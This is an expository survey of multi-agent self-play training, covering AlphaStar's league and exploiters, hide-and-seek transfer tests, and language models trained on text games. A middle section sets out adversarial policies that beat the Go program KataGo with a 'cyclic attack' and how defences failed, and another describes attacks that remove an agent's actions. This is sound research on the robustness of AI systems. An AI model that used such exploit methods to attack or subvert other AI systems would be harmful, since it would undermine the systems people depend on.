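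Their example of a purely cyclic game treats each agent as a point on a disc. The result of (v₁, v₂) against (w₁, w₂) is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The points A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1) beat each other in a cycle. A beats B by 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, B beats C by 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = 1, and C beats A by (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1. No point on the disc beats all the others, so an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall.

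One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against an even mix of all its past versions. Against equal numbers of Immortal, Void Ray and Stalker players, specialising in any one unit gains nothing, so the agent stops cycling from one counter-strategy to the next. OpenAI Five partly adopted this method, playing 80 per cent of its games against itself and 20 per cent against past versions.

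Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* why a learner may need many opponents at once. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles at each skill level as the width. Cycles are rare among the very worst and very best strategies and common in between. If a new agent must beat a population that covers every style at its level, it cannot succeed by switching styles and has to become more skilful.

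The researchers prove a version of this for idealised games in which cycles occur only within a skill level. They also prove that real games contain enormous cycles, including one of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go. But most strategies in these cycles are so weak that nobody would play them, so the proof is little help in estimating how often self-play gets caught in one.

### Who plays whom

AlphaStar's league trained 12 learning agents, four for each race, for 44 days. From time to time, the program froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end, the league had almost 900 of these copies. Every agent started as a network that imitated human players, and a "reset" returned an agent to that starting point.

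| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Job | Beat everyone | Find flaws in the main agents | Find flaws shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% older main agents they can no longer beat, and saved main exploiters | Current main agents, or saved ones when the current ones are too strong | All saved players |
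| Saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every save | After a save, with a 25% chance |

If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, it played the 15 per cent of games reserved for them against current main agents instead, which brought those games to half its total.

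DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by repeating whatever trick the player handles badly, rather than trying to become good all-round players themselves. An exploiter can therefore be useful even if most of the league would beat it. Resets stop it from refining one trick indefinitely, since a fresh start may lead it to another.

A newly reset exploiter would lose almost every game against a strong main agent and learn little. So when a main exploiter's chance of winning was below 20 per cent, it played half its games against saved versions of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level.

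### The rule for choosing opponents

An even mix of saved players wastes games on opponents that an agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play, in which the chance of meeting a saved player depends on x, the agent's win rate against that player. The default weight is

(1 − x)ᵖ

The program divides each opponent's weight by the sum of all the weights to get that opponent's share of games. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The example below uses p = 2, as DI-engine, an open-source re-implementation, does when it matches a main agent against past exploiters.

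| Win rate against the opponent | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with the weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second rule, which favours evenly matched opponents, much like the matchmaking in capture the flag. Main exploiters used it against saved players, as did struggling main agents.

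The default rule matters most when a single exploiter joins a large league. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 95 per cent of the time and one exploiter only 20 per cent of the time. An even mix would give the exploiter one game in 900, so losing to it would barely lower the agent's average win rate. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.64 and the other players' weights total about 2.25, so the exploiter gets 22 per cent of the games.

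This moves the agent's goal from a high average score towards a high worst score, the guaranteed value that the hiders maximised in the fort-and-ramp example. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation of that goal. However, the rule is limited by the league because it accounts only for saved players, not every possible opponent.

### What the league added

To measure each part's contribution, Vinyals and colleagues retrained smaller versions of the system on one map, in Protoss-versus-Protoss games, for 10 billion steps. They rated the resulting agents on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's very easy bot scores 418, and its elite bot scores 603.

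Main agents that trained only with each other reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters to the league raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's formula, the 284-point gap between the first and last ratings means the higher-rated agent wins about two games in three. The researchers also measured how well the best mix of players from one league does against the best mix from another. In the same order, the three leagues scored 6, 35 and 62 per cent.

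The test probably somewhat overstates the benefit of training with exploiters. Its opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained with exploiters were better prepared for that kind of opponent.

A second comparison left out the exploiters and varied how main agents chose their opponents.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
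|---|---|---|
| Even mix of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by the (1 − x)ᵖ rule | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half chosen by the rule | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors. Adding past versions of the agent as opponents hardly changed its rating but prevented most of the forgetting. The two methods that used only past versions produced agents rated much lower, perhaps because old versions offer too little challenge.

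In the full league, rock-paper-scissors cycles were common among the exploiters and rare among the main agents. For Protoss against Protoss, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents, where a win meant beating the other player at least 70 per cent of the time. If main agents made up a quarter of the saved players and any three players were equally likely to form a cycle, about one cycle in 64 would involve main agents alone, but the actual share was about one in 15,000.

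The newest main agents consistently beat the older ones. The league seems to have achieved its main purpose, since the main agents improved while the exploiters cycled without making overall progress.

### What came from people

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which started with random behaviour and used no human data, AlphaStar's agents started by learning from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. A network learned to predict each player's next action, then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. After this training, it could build every unit in the game and played better than 84 per cent of ranked players.

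Human play also guided the later training. All agents received a penalty whenever their action probabilities departed from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents also received a human strategy to follow and rewards for matching it. One reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's first 20 buildings and units into the human player's list, and others depended on what the agent built over the whole game. Each kind of reward applied with a probability of 25 per cent, so the main agents also practised without it. In the final tests against people, AlphaStar had no set strategy to follow.

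| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the very easy bot. Human data gave the agent a better starting point and also helped during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained agent's score by only 84 points when the agent was free to drift away from human play, but by 464 when a penalty kept it close.

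Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it handles them badly and loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to build the right structures in the right order and then learn to fly well, over thousands of steps. The penalty keeps the agent using aircraft long enough to improve with them.

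In hide-and-seek, each discovery was one or two skills away from the last, and the agents were rewarded at every step. An AlphaStar agent chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and its only reward that does not come from human play arrives at the end of the game, so it is unsurprising that AlphaStar needed human data and the hide-and-seek agents did not. But the test of AlphaStar without human games ran for 10 billion steps, less than a third of what the hide-and-seek agents needed to learn ramp locking. Steps in the two games are not equivalent, and the test does not show what AlphaStar would have learned from a much longer run.

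A smaller copy of the league needed extra help to keep its strategies varied. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the method for Zerg against Zerg at the Chinese company Tencent in *TStarBot-X*, and their agents learned from game data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Although the training began with imitation and included exploiters, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days in every training run. The researchers restored variety by training separate exploiters on groups of human games that featured particular units or strategies. They also used hand-written rules to teach the main agent some basic facts about which units counter which.

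### Control strategies and their origins

AlphaStar's best-documented control strategy is blocking a gap in its own wall. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar built a defensive wall out of buildings and plugged the gap it had left with a single unit, which does the same job as the guard in the doorway. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the research, credited ordinary reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters, because an exploiter would be likely to sneak through an imperfect wall.

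His explanation fits the way the league works, but it does not mean that AlphaStar discovered the strategy. Human players also wall off their bases and block the gap with a unit, so the recorded games presumably include many examples. AlphaStar probably learned the wall by imitation, and the exploiters then punished it for leaving the gap open. Training a version without exploiters could test this, but the researchers do not report doing so for this behaviour.

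Other examples come from an earlier version, which played only Protoss on a single map, did not have to move a camera to see the battlefield and had looser limits on its speed. In December 2018, it won all ten official games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) and Dario Wünsch (TLO). An earlier post with the same title, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), describes how strategies changed in its league. Agents at first favoured risky early attacks, then dropped them. Later agents built more workers than usual, or sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the enemy's workers.

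The Oracle attack is resource denial because it reduces the opponent's income. Building extra workers is closer to a defence against resource denial, because a player with spare workers loses less when an enemy raids the base. According to GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*, Vinyals suggested that the surplus might challenge the accepted wisdom among top players. Building extra workers is more likely to be a discovery than the Oracle attack, since it departs from what the agents had copied. Players already used Oracles to attack workers, so the only new part of that strategy may be the willingness to lose the Oracles.

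In the earlier league, the developers gave some agents extra goals, such as winning with more of a particular unit, to keep the agents different from each other. These goals make it hard to tell which unit choices, including even the surplus of workers, the agents found on their own.

The exploiters in the final version are a clearer case of discovery, because they had no human strategy to follow and no rewards for matching one. Their choice of units changed more rapidly during training than the main agents' did. The unit combinations that beat the main agents therefore count as discovered, although the exploiters started with human skills and the penalty kept them near human play.

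The limits on speed also shaped what AlphaStar learned. The final version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch, who was already involved in the project when he lost to the earlier version, told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and a single, perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies after the developers tightened the limits. In the small-scale tests, agents with no limit reached a rating of 1,392, while those with the standard limit reached 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents focus more on controlling their units precisely and less on learning different strategies.

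### Whether the exploiters kept working

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. They also tested the main agents against 17 strategies that the league had not trained against, such as early flying units, and the agents beat more of these strategies over time.

A second Tencent team offers a less favourable explanation. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. A main exploiter restarts from the imitation network after every save, while the main agent keeps improving. Late in training, the exploiter therefore has to improve much more in the same number of steps, and it may fail even if the main agent still has serious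 flaws.

The exploiters' falling success fits both explanations. The 17 test strategies support the first, but people chose them by hand, and they cover a small part of what an opponent might do. Huang and colleagues also point to AlphaStar's published games against people, in which it lost to uncommon strategies.

Huang and colleagues addressed this by giving each new exploiter a particular kind of strategy to work on. Some started from the main agent's current network and perfected a strategy that often won for the main agent. Others started from the imitation network and practised human strategies that the main agent carried out badly. Huang and colleagues report that these exploiters found more weaknesses than the original kind. Like Han and colleagues, they used human games to guide the exploiters' search.

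Training against opponents that search for weaknesses also works outside StarCraft. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested how much a selfish agent could take from a cooperative group, on a scale that reaches 6 for a group with no protection. The agent could take 1.20 to 1.51 from a group that had trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 from a group that had trained against one fixed opponent.

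### Ratings against people

In the final tests, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the official online service, which matched it with people of similar rating. It used anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed in advance that they might face it.

| Race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins in the final 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
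| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

The imitation networks had an average rating of 3,699, so league training accounts for the rise from the top 16 per cent of players to the top 0.2 per cent. These percentages are based on about 90,000 active players on the European server, and AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps then in use. All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, the highest of the game's seven divisions. They come from games against people who did not know who their opponent was, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they do not show how AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

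## Do the learned strategies survive new opponents, maps and tasks?

AlphaStar's ratings don't show how well it would do against someone who had studied it. Tests of the other three systems come closer to answering this. A test can change the opponent, the conditions within the same game (such as the map or the number of players) or the task itself. An agent can pass one kind of test and fail another, since it is still playing the game it practised when only the opponent changes.

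### New opponents

For four days in April 2019, after the match against Team OG, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues wanted to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

This win rate counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five, more than two-fifths of its total wins. People often quit when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw which heroes each side had. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent, so they hardly affect the win rate. A more serious limit is that the average team played just over two games, too few to find a weakness and learn to exploit it repeatedly.

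Jaderberg and colleagues let the two professional testers play the same pair of capture-the-flag agents for twelve hours. The testers won a quarter of their games and drew another 6.3 per cent. Pairs of people in the main tournament, who had much less practice, never beat two agents. Practice may explain the difference, but the testers were also professionals and could talk to each other.

### Weak attackers that beat a superhuman Go program

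Researchers have found flaws in superhuman Go programs by having other programs play far more games against a fixed opponent than people could. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. It chooses each move with a search guided by a neural network, and search length is measured in visits. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

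Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million.

Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the attacker's method, the cyclic attack. The attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

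KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about one in a thousand training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The improved KataGo beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further, and it beat the improved KataGo with variants of the attack.

They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might misjudge large groups of stones.

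| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training from attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training from attack positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training from more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds | Training against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
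| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind it. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but attacking it still took much less computing power than defending it. The last attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 26 per cent as much computing power as the KataGo it faced. A separate attacker needed less than 5 per cent and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

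The nine rounds resemble, on a smaller scale, the use of exploiters in AlphaStar's league. The final KataGo beat the earlier attackers but still often lost to new ones. The declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have trained a new agent to beat AlphaStar.

Almost all the successful attacks were variants of the original, differing in details such as the size of the inner group, and people found them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to answer the variants it had encountered without learning the general rule. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. They suggest that training with a population of opponents might work better, but did not test this.

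In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing power. Without training an attacker, it searches for situations that a trained policy handles badly. That could help researchers collect more examples to train against, but it doesn't solve the problem of generalising from them.

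*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes another weakness of agents trained by self-play, which an attacker can exploit by taking away some of their usual actions. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research, a normally trained agent lost 0.58 when the attacker did this only during testing. Agents that continued training without those actions lost 2.65, and agents trained from scratch without them lost 2.71. Agents trained with randomly chosen actions missing did no better, losing 2.64. One reason may be that opponents also learn to exploit the missing actions. In another comparison, the attack did more damage when the opponent had learned alongside the victim than when the opponent was fixed.

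KataGo also lost in more ordinary play in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin began the deciding game with a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of 18.5 points and a 99 per cent chance of winning. Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The two sides mostly competed for territory, without a fierce fight in the middle of the game. The match is therefore evidence about the size of KataGo's lead over people, not about the cyclic flaw.

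### More ramps, new maps and human partners

Baker and colleagues put trained hide-and-seek agents, without further training, into arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. The agents' network could accept the extra objects because it processes every box with the same weights, does the same for ramps, and then averages the results.

The hiders' score fell gradually with four to six hiders instead of one to three, as one would expect when the whole team loses points if any hider is seen. It also fell only gradually with three or four ramps instead of two, and extra boxes made little difference.

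Of these experiments, the test with extra ramps comes closest to measuring whether resource denial carries over. An unsecured ramp gives the seekers a way in, so the hiders probably secured at least some of the extra ones. But the seekers used the same network and were also in an unfamiliar arena, so they may have played worse. Counting the locked ramps would give more direct evidence.

In capture the flag, the developers tested the agents on randomly generated maps held out of training. The agents still won more often than people did. They had learned to find their way around new layouts, although the same program generated the training and test maps, so the agents had already trained on maps of the same kind.

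The evidence on human partners is thinner. Teams of one person and one agent rarely won, but Jaderberg and colleagues take those wins as a sign that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. A strong agent that ignored its partner might have won as often. A fairer test would compare the agent's results when its partner is a person, another agent or a player that stands still.

Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, released new versions of the game during the OpenAI Five project. OpenAI adapted the network to each one, using a set of techniques it called surgery, and then continued training. It did not test whether the existing policy could handle a new version without these changes. The last new version came eight days before the match against OG. The team also used surgery for its own changes to the network and the training, more than twenty times in ten months. This saved a great deal of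 time, but the final agent was weaker than Rerun, which was trained from scratch on the final version.

Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments with Atari games in which a policy could fail when researchers changed only the game's mode. A new mode can alter the rewards, the opponents or the effects of actions while leaving the game recognisably the same.

### Five tests outside hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues also tested whether training on hide-and-seek helps agents learn other tasks. They designed five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of actions, observations and objects as the original game. For four of these, they replaced the last layer of the trained network with a random one and continued training on the new task. They compared the results with those of a network pretrained on novelty rewards and one trained from scratch.

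For object counting, by contrast, the researchers froze the trained network and trained only a small new output layer to read the answer from the network's memory.

| Test | What the agent does | What it measures | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watches six boxes move left or right behind walls, then estimates how many went each way | Keeping track of objects out of sight | Slightly worse than novelty training |
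| Lock and return | Finds and locks a box among six rooms, then returns to its starting point | Remembering a place while doing something else | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Locks four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross between three rooms | Exploration, memory and navigation | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Places a box on each of one to four marked sites | Moving objects to chosen places | Slightly better than both alternatives |
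| Shelter construction | Builds a shelter around a cylinder with eight boxes | Building with objects | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because hiders already build shelters. In the new task, the agent protects a cylinder instead of itself, with no seekers to avoid and no locked room or wall to build against. Even so, a policy that had learned to enclose things should have had an advantage.

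Baker and colleagues explain the mixed results by distinguishing features from skills. A feature is information the network extracts about its surroundings, such as the position of a nearby box. A skill is a way of acting, such as building a fort out of several boxes. They think pretraining helped in three tasks because the agents could reuse features, while the other two would have required reusing skills. In their view, skills were harder to reuse because they were entangled with everything else the network had learned in hide-and-seek.

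They offer this as a conjecture, but a second experiment supports part of it. They repeated the five tests with policies from each of the six stages of play. In lock and return, performance improved with every stage, and the policy from the last stage did 20 per cent better than the one from the first. In the building tasks, a policy from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as later ones, so learning to build forts and lock ramps had given the agents little they could use elsewhere.

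Object counting fits the explanation less well. The policy from the first stage did far better than all the others, including the comparison networks, but the agents lost this ability as training went on. Perhaps keeping track of moving objects mattered more when the game was mostly chasing. The researchers suspect that counting depends on abilities not closely related to tool use.

The design of the tests may also have favoured features over skills. The last layer of a policy network turns the earlier layers' output into choices of action. Replacing it with a random layer discards part of what the agent learned about how to act, but leaves most of its features in place. A test that kept the last layer where the task allowed it could measure the effect of replacing it.

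### Training on many games

Researchers have since tried to get broader transfer by training on more varied games. In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the players' goals. After training on a huge variety of these games, the agents did well at some that DeepMind had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. Their skills transferred much more broadly than those of the earlier hide-and-seek agents. But the new games took place in the same kind of world, with the same controls and ways of describing a goal, so the agents had less to learn than they would have in a different video game.

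Later systems have tried to cross that gap with a single policy that plays many games. DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in commercial games, and NitroGen, from 2026, learns to control games without instructions. Luo and colleagues describe a study that compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and network size. Training on more varied worlds helped agents in related worlds but did little in distant ones. At first the agents improved almost everywhere, as they learned to use the controls. Later gains were limited to the worlds they had trained on and similar ones.

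The same pattern appears in smaller tests. Gamer, a 2026 system, trained first on about 2,400 hours of recorded play, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from one game, Honkai: Star Rail, and finally by reinforcement learning. On two side quests from that game that its developers had kept out of training, the last two stages together raised its success rate from 34.4 to 80.0 per cent on one and from 47.9 to 83.6 per cent on the other. In another study, a small model learned from scripted experts in two or three browser games and then tried two unfamiliar ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while other methods reached at most 19 and 12. On a harder second task, which required playing well for longer, no method succeeded in any of its 30 attempts.

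One way to avoid entangled skills is to store them outside the network. Luo and colleagues report an experiment in which agents playing NetHack, a complex dungeon game, could use a library of skills written as code. Without training, these agents got nearly three times as far as agents that had to choose every basic action, and each game cost 86 per cent less to run. Baker and colleagues' agents had no such library, and their fort-building was spread across the weights of one network.

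General-purpose models have much broader knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar game, but they can be too slow for a game like Dota 2. On four benchmarks in Luo and colleagues' survey, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the game kept running while the model was thinking. The average score of a much smaller model trained for games fell by 4.4 points, to 29.5.

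### A habit of denial or a routine with ramps?

None of the five transfer tests included an opponent, so they could not show whether agents had learned to take tools away from others. Later tests of broader transfer mostly measured progress through a game, which does not show this either.

Ramp defence did appear again when Baker and colleagues changed hide-and-seek. In the version where hiders ate food that stayed in one place, play went through the same first four stages as before, and the hiders secured the ramps in the fourth. In the simplified arena, they pulled the ramp indoors. But the researchers trained new agents for each game, and in each the hiders learned to defend against ramps only after the seekers had learned to use them. Each set of hiders therefore learned the strategy afresh, under the same pressure from the rules and a learning opponent to deny the other side its tools.

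If the trained hiders had learned a general habit of keeping useful objects from the seekers, they could apply it to an unfamiliar object. Researchers could test this by replacing the ramps with ladders, letting the seekers learn to climb them, and checking whether the hiders took the ladders away without further training. The hiders would also need some sign that ladders were useful to the seekers, such as seeing a seeker climb one.

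The existing results give little reason to expect the learned strategies to survive new opponents, maps and tasks. Hiders coped with a few more ramps, but their experience of building forts did not help them build a shelter around a cylinder. KataGo was trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still missed slightly different ones. This evidence suggests that the hiders learned a routine for handling ramps and boxes that works with somewhat more of them. It does not show that they learned to deny tools to opponents more generally.

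## Language-model agents trained together

The hide-and-seek agents started with random behaviour, so whatever they learned to do with ramps came from the game. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has already been trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which covers poker, military tactics, office management and very probably the hide-and-seek experiment itself. If two such models trained together and began to lock away each other's tools, it would be hard to tell whether the joint training had produced the strategy or only brought out something they had learned from the text.

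It is hard to tell whether a language model's strategy came from joint training or from the human writing it learned from. AlphaStar raised the same problem on a smaller scale, but Vinyals and colleagues could retrain it without human games and compare the results. Researchers can't do this with a language model, because it can do nothing useful without its training text. They can instead compare the model before and after joint training, using the same instructions. A strategy that appears only afterwards is at least partly a result of joint training, although its parts may still come from human writing.

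Most teams of language models are not trained as teams, so they offer no learned teamwork to compare with that of game-playing agents. A developer gives several copies of a model different written instructions (prompts) and lets them pass messages or files to each other. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks and named Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the clearest public example of trained coordination. OpenAI's Codex runs several coding agents in parallel, and Anthropic had sixteen copies of its model Claude build a C compiler together. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no public statement from either company on whether it trains its agents to coordinate.

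A team is trained if reinforcement learning changed at least one member's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. A team whose weights all stayed fixed is a prompted team, even if a program improved its prompts.

### Self-play on text games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, came closest to the self-play of the earlier game agents. They trained small language models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation. One model plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which side it is on. At each turn it receives the state of the game as text and writes some reasoning followed by a move. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

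After each game, training makes everything a player wrote more or less likely, depending on that player's advantage A:

A = R − b, where b ← αb + (1 − α)R

The method subtracts b, a running average of past results, from the player's result R, and α sets how slowly b changes. Each game and each side has its own b. Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win for the first player then counts as 0.6, while a win for the second, which is harder to get, counts as 1.4. A single average for both sides would stay near 0, because their results always cancel out, so subtracting it would have little effect. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, after about 200 of the 400 training steps the model stopped reasoning and wrote empty passages before its moves.

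They measured the effect on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics and science, that contain no games. The scores below are averages for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating a stronger model's games of Kuhn Poker | 37.4 |
| Imitating a stronger model at all three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

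Self-play beat both imitation and training against a fixed opponent, whose habits the model learned to exploit. The autocurriculum created by an improving opponent therefore seems to matter for language models too. But Kuhn Poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained, so there is only weak evidence that the three games teach complementary skills.

The transfer is much larger than in hide-and-seek, where earlier training barely helped with related tasks. One likely reason is that the model could already do some mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that it carried over habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. Both are common in mathematical writing, so self-play probably made the model use them more often. A model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points, which suggests that part of the larger gain came from learning to reason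 before answering.

SPIRAL has no teammates, whereas *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one cooperative game and one competitive one. In the cooperative game, a speaker describes a target object one feature at a time and a listener tries to pick it out. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how many turns they take to succeed. If the target has four relevant features and two sensible players would need two turns, success after two turns earns 1, after three turns 0.25 and after four almost nothing. A lucky guess after one turn also earns 0.25, so the rule favours sound inference over guessing.

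In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to work out the word first. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each player as if the other would stay the same. Wang and colleagues added a term to the update that estimates how a change in one player will alter what the other learns next, and how that will in turn affect the first player. They report that models trained this way also did better than conventionally trained ones on unfamiliar strategic games.

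The models first learned from 47,000 recorded dialogues, most written by other language models. For the cooperative game, a program had calculated what an ideal speaker would mention and what an ideal listener would choose. This training had therefore already demonstrated the basic ways of playing, and self-play could only have refined them.

### Trained and prompted entries in one contest

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025 that put trained and prompted agents into the same games. Seventy-six teams of researchers submitted 944 agents. The games were Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can talk; the word game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, in which hidden culprits try to avoid discovery.

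The team In2AI used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model that won the combined ranking for the first three games, both among small models and in the open division. In the open division it finished ahead of a prompted GPT-5, a far larger system, and narrowly beat the runner-up by 38.0 rating points to 37.1. Five of the six top entries in the open division's two rankings were not trained for these games and relied on stronger models, prompts and supporting software.

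Ratings in this contest also reflect how well agents followed the rules. In the final stage, 38.6 per cent of Codenames games ended because of an illegal clue, and half of the Secret Mafia games contained an error. An agent could therefore raise its rating without better strategy, by making legal moves while others made illegal ones.

Extra structure sometimes hurt models that had not trained with it. One Secret Mafia team added a module for memory and deduction to its prompted agent, and the agent's win rate fell from 25 to 16.7 per cent. After the model trained on examples of a stronger model's play, the same design won 45 per cent of its games. Another team kept its language model frozen and trained only a separate decision-making policy, to avoid the instability of adapting the whole system.

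Several teams found that their models tended not to lie when playing the culprits. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to the training that makes chatbots truthful. A language model may fail to use a competitive strategy even though its training text describes that strategy in detail. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, had no earlier training to discourage any move the physics allowed.

### A lead agent and its helpers

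Commercial systems often put one agent in charge of others. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls such a system an agent swarm if the lead agent creates its helpers while it works, gives each a role, tools and a subtask, and combines their results. In a fixed workflow, a person chooses the agents beforehand.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes training a lead agent on tasks that are slow to do one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large sets of files. The prompts did not tell the agent to split the work, but it could create helpers and assign them subtasks. It received their answers in the same way as search results.

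Only the lead agent learned. The helpers were frozen copies from earlier in training, which avoided the credit assignment problem and kept the lead agent's environment stable as it learned. Moonshot kept this design for the next version and summed it up in Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach".

The lead agent's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

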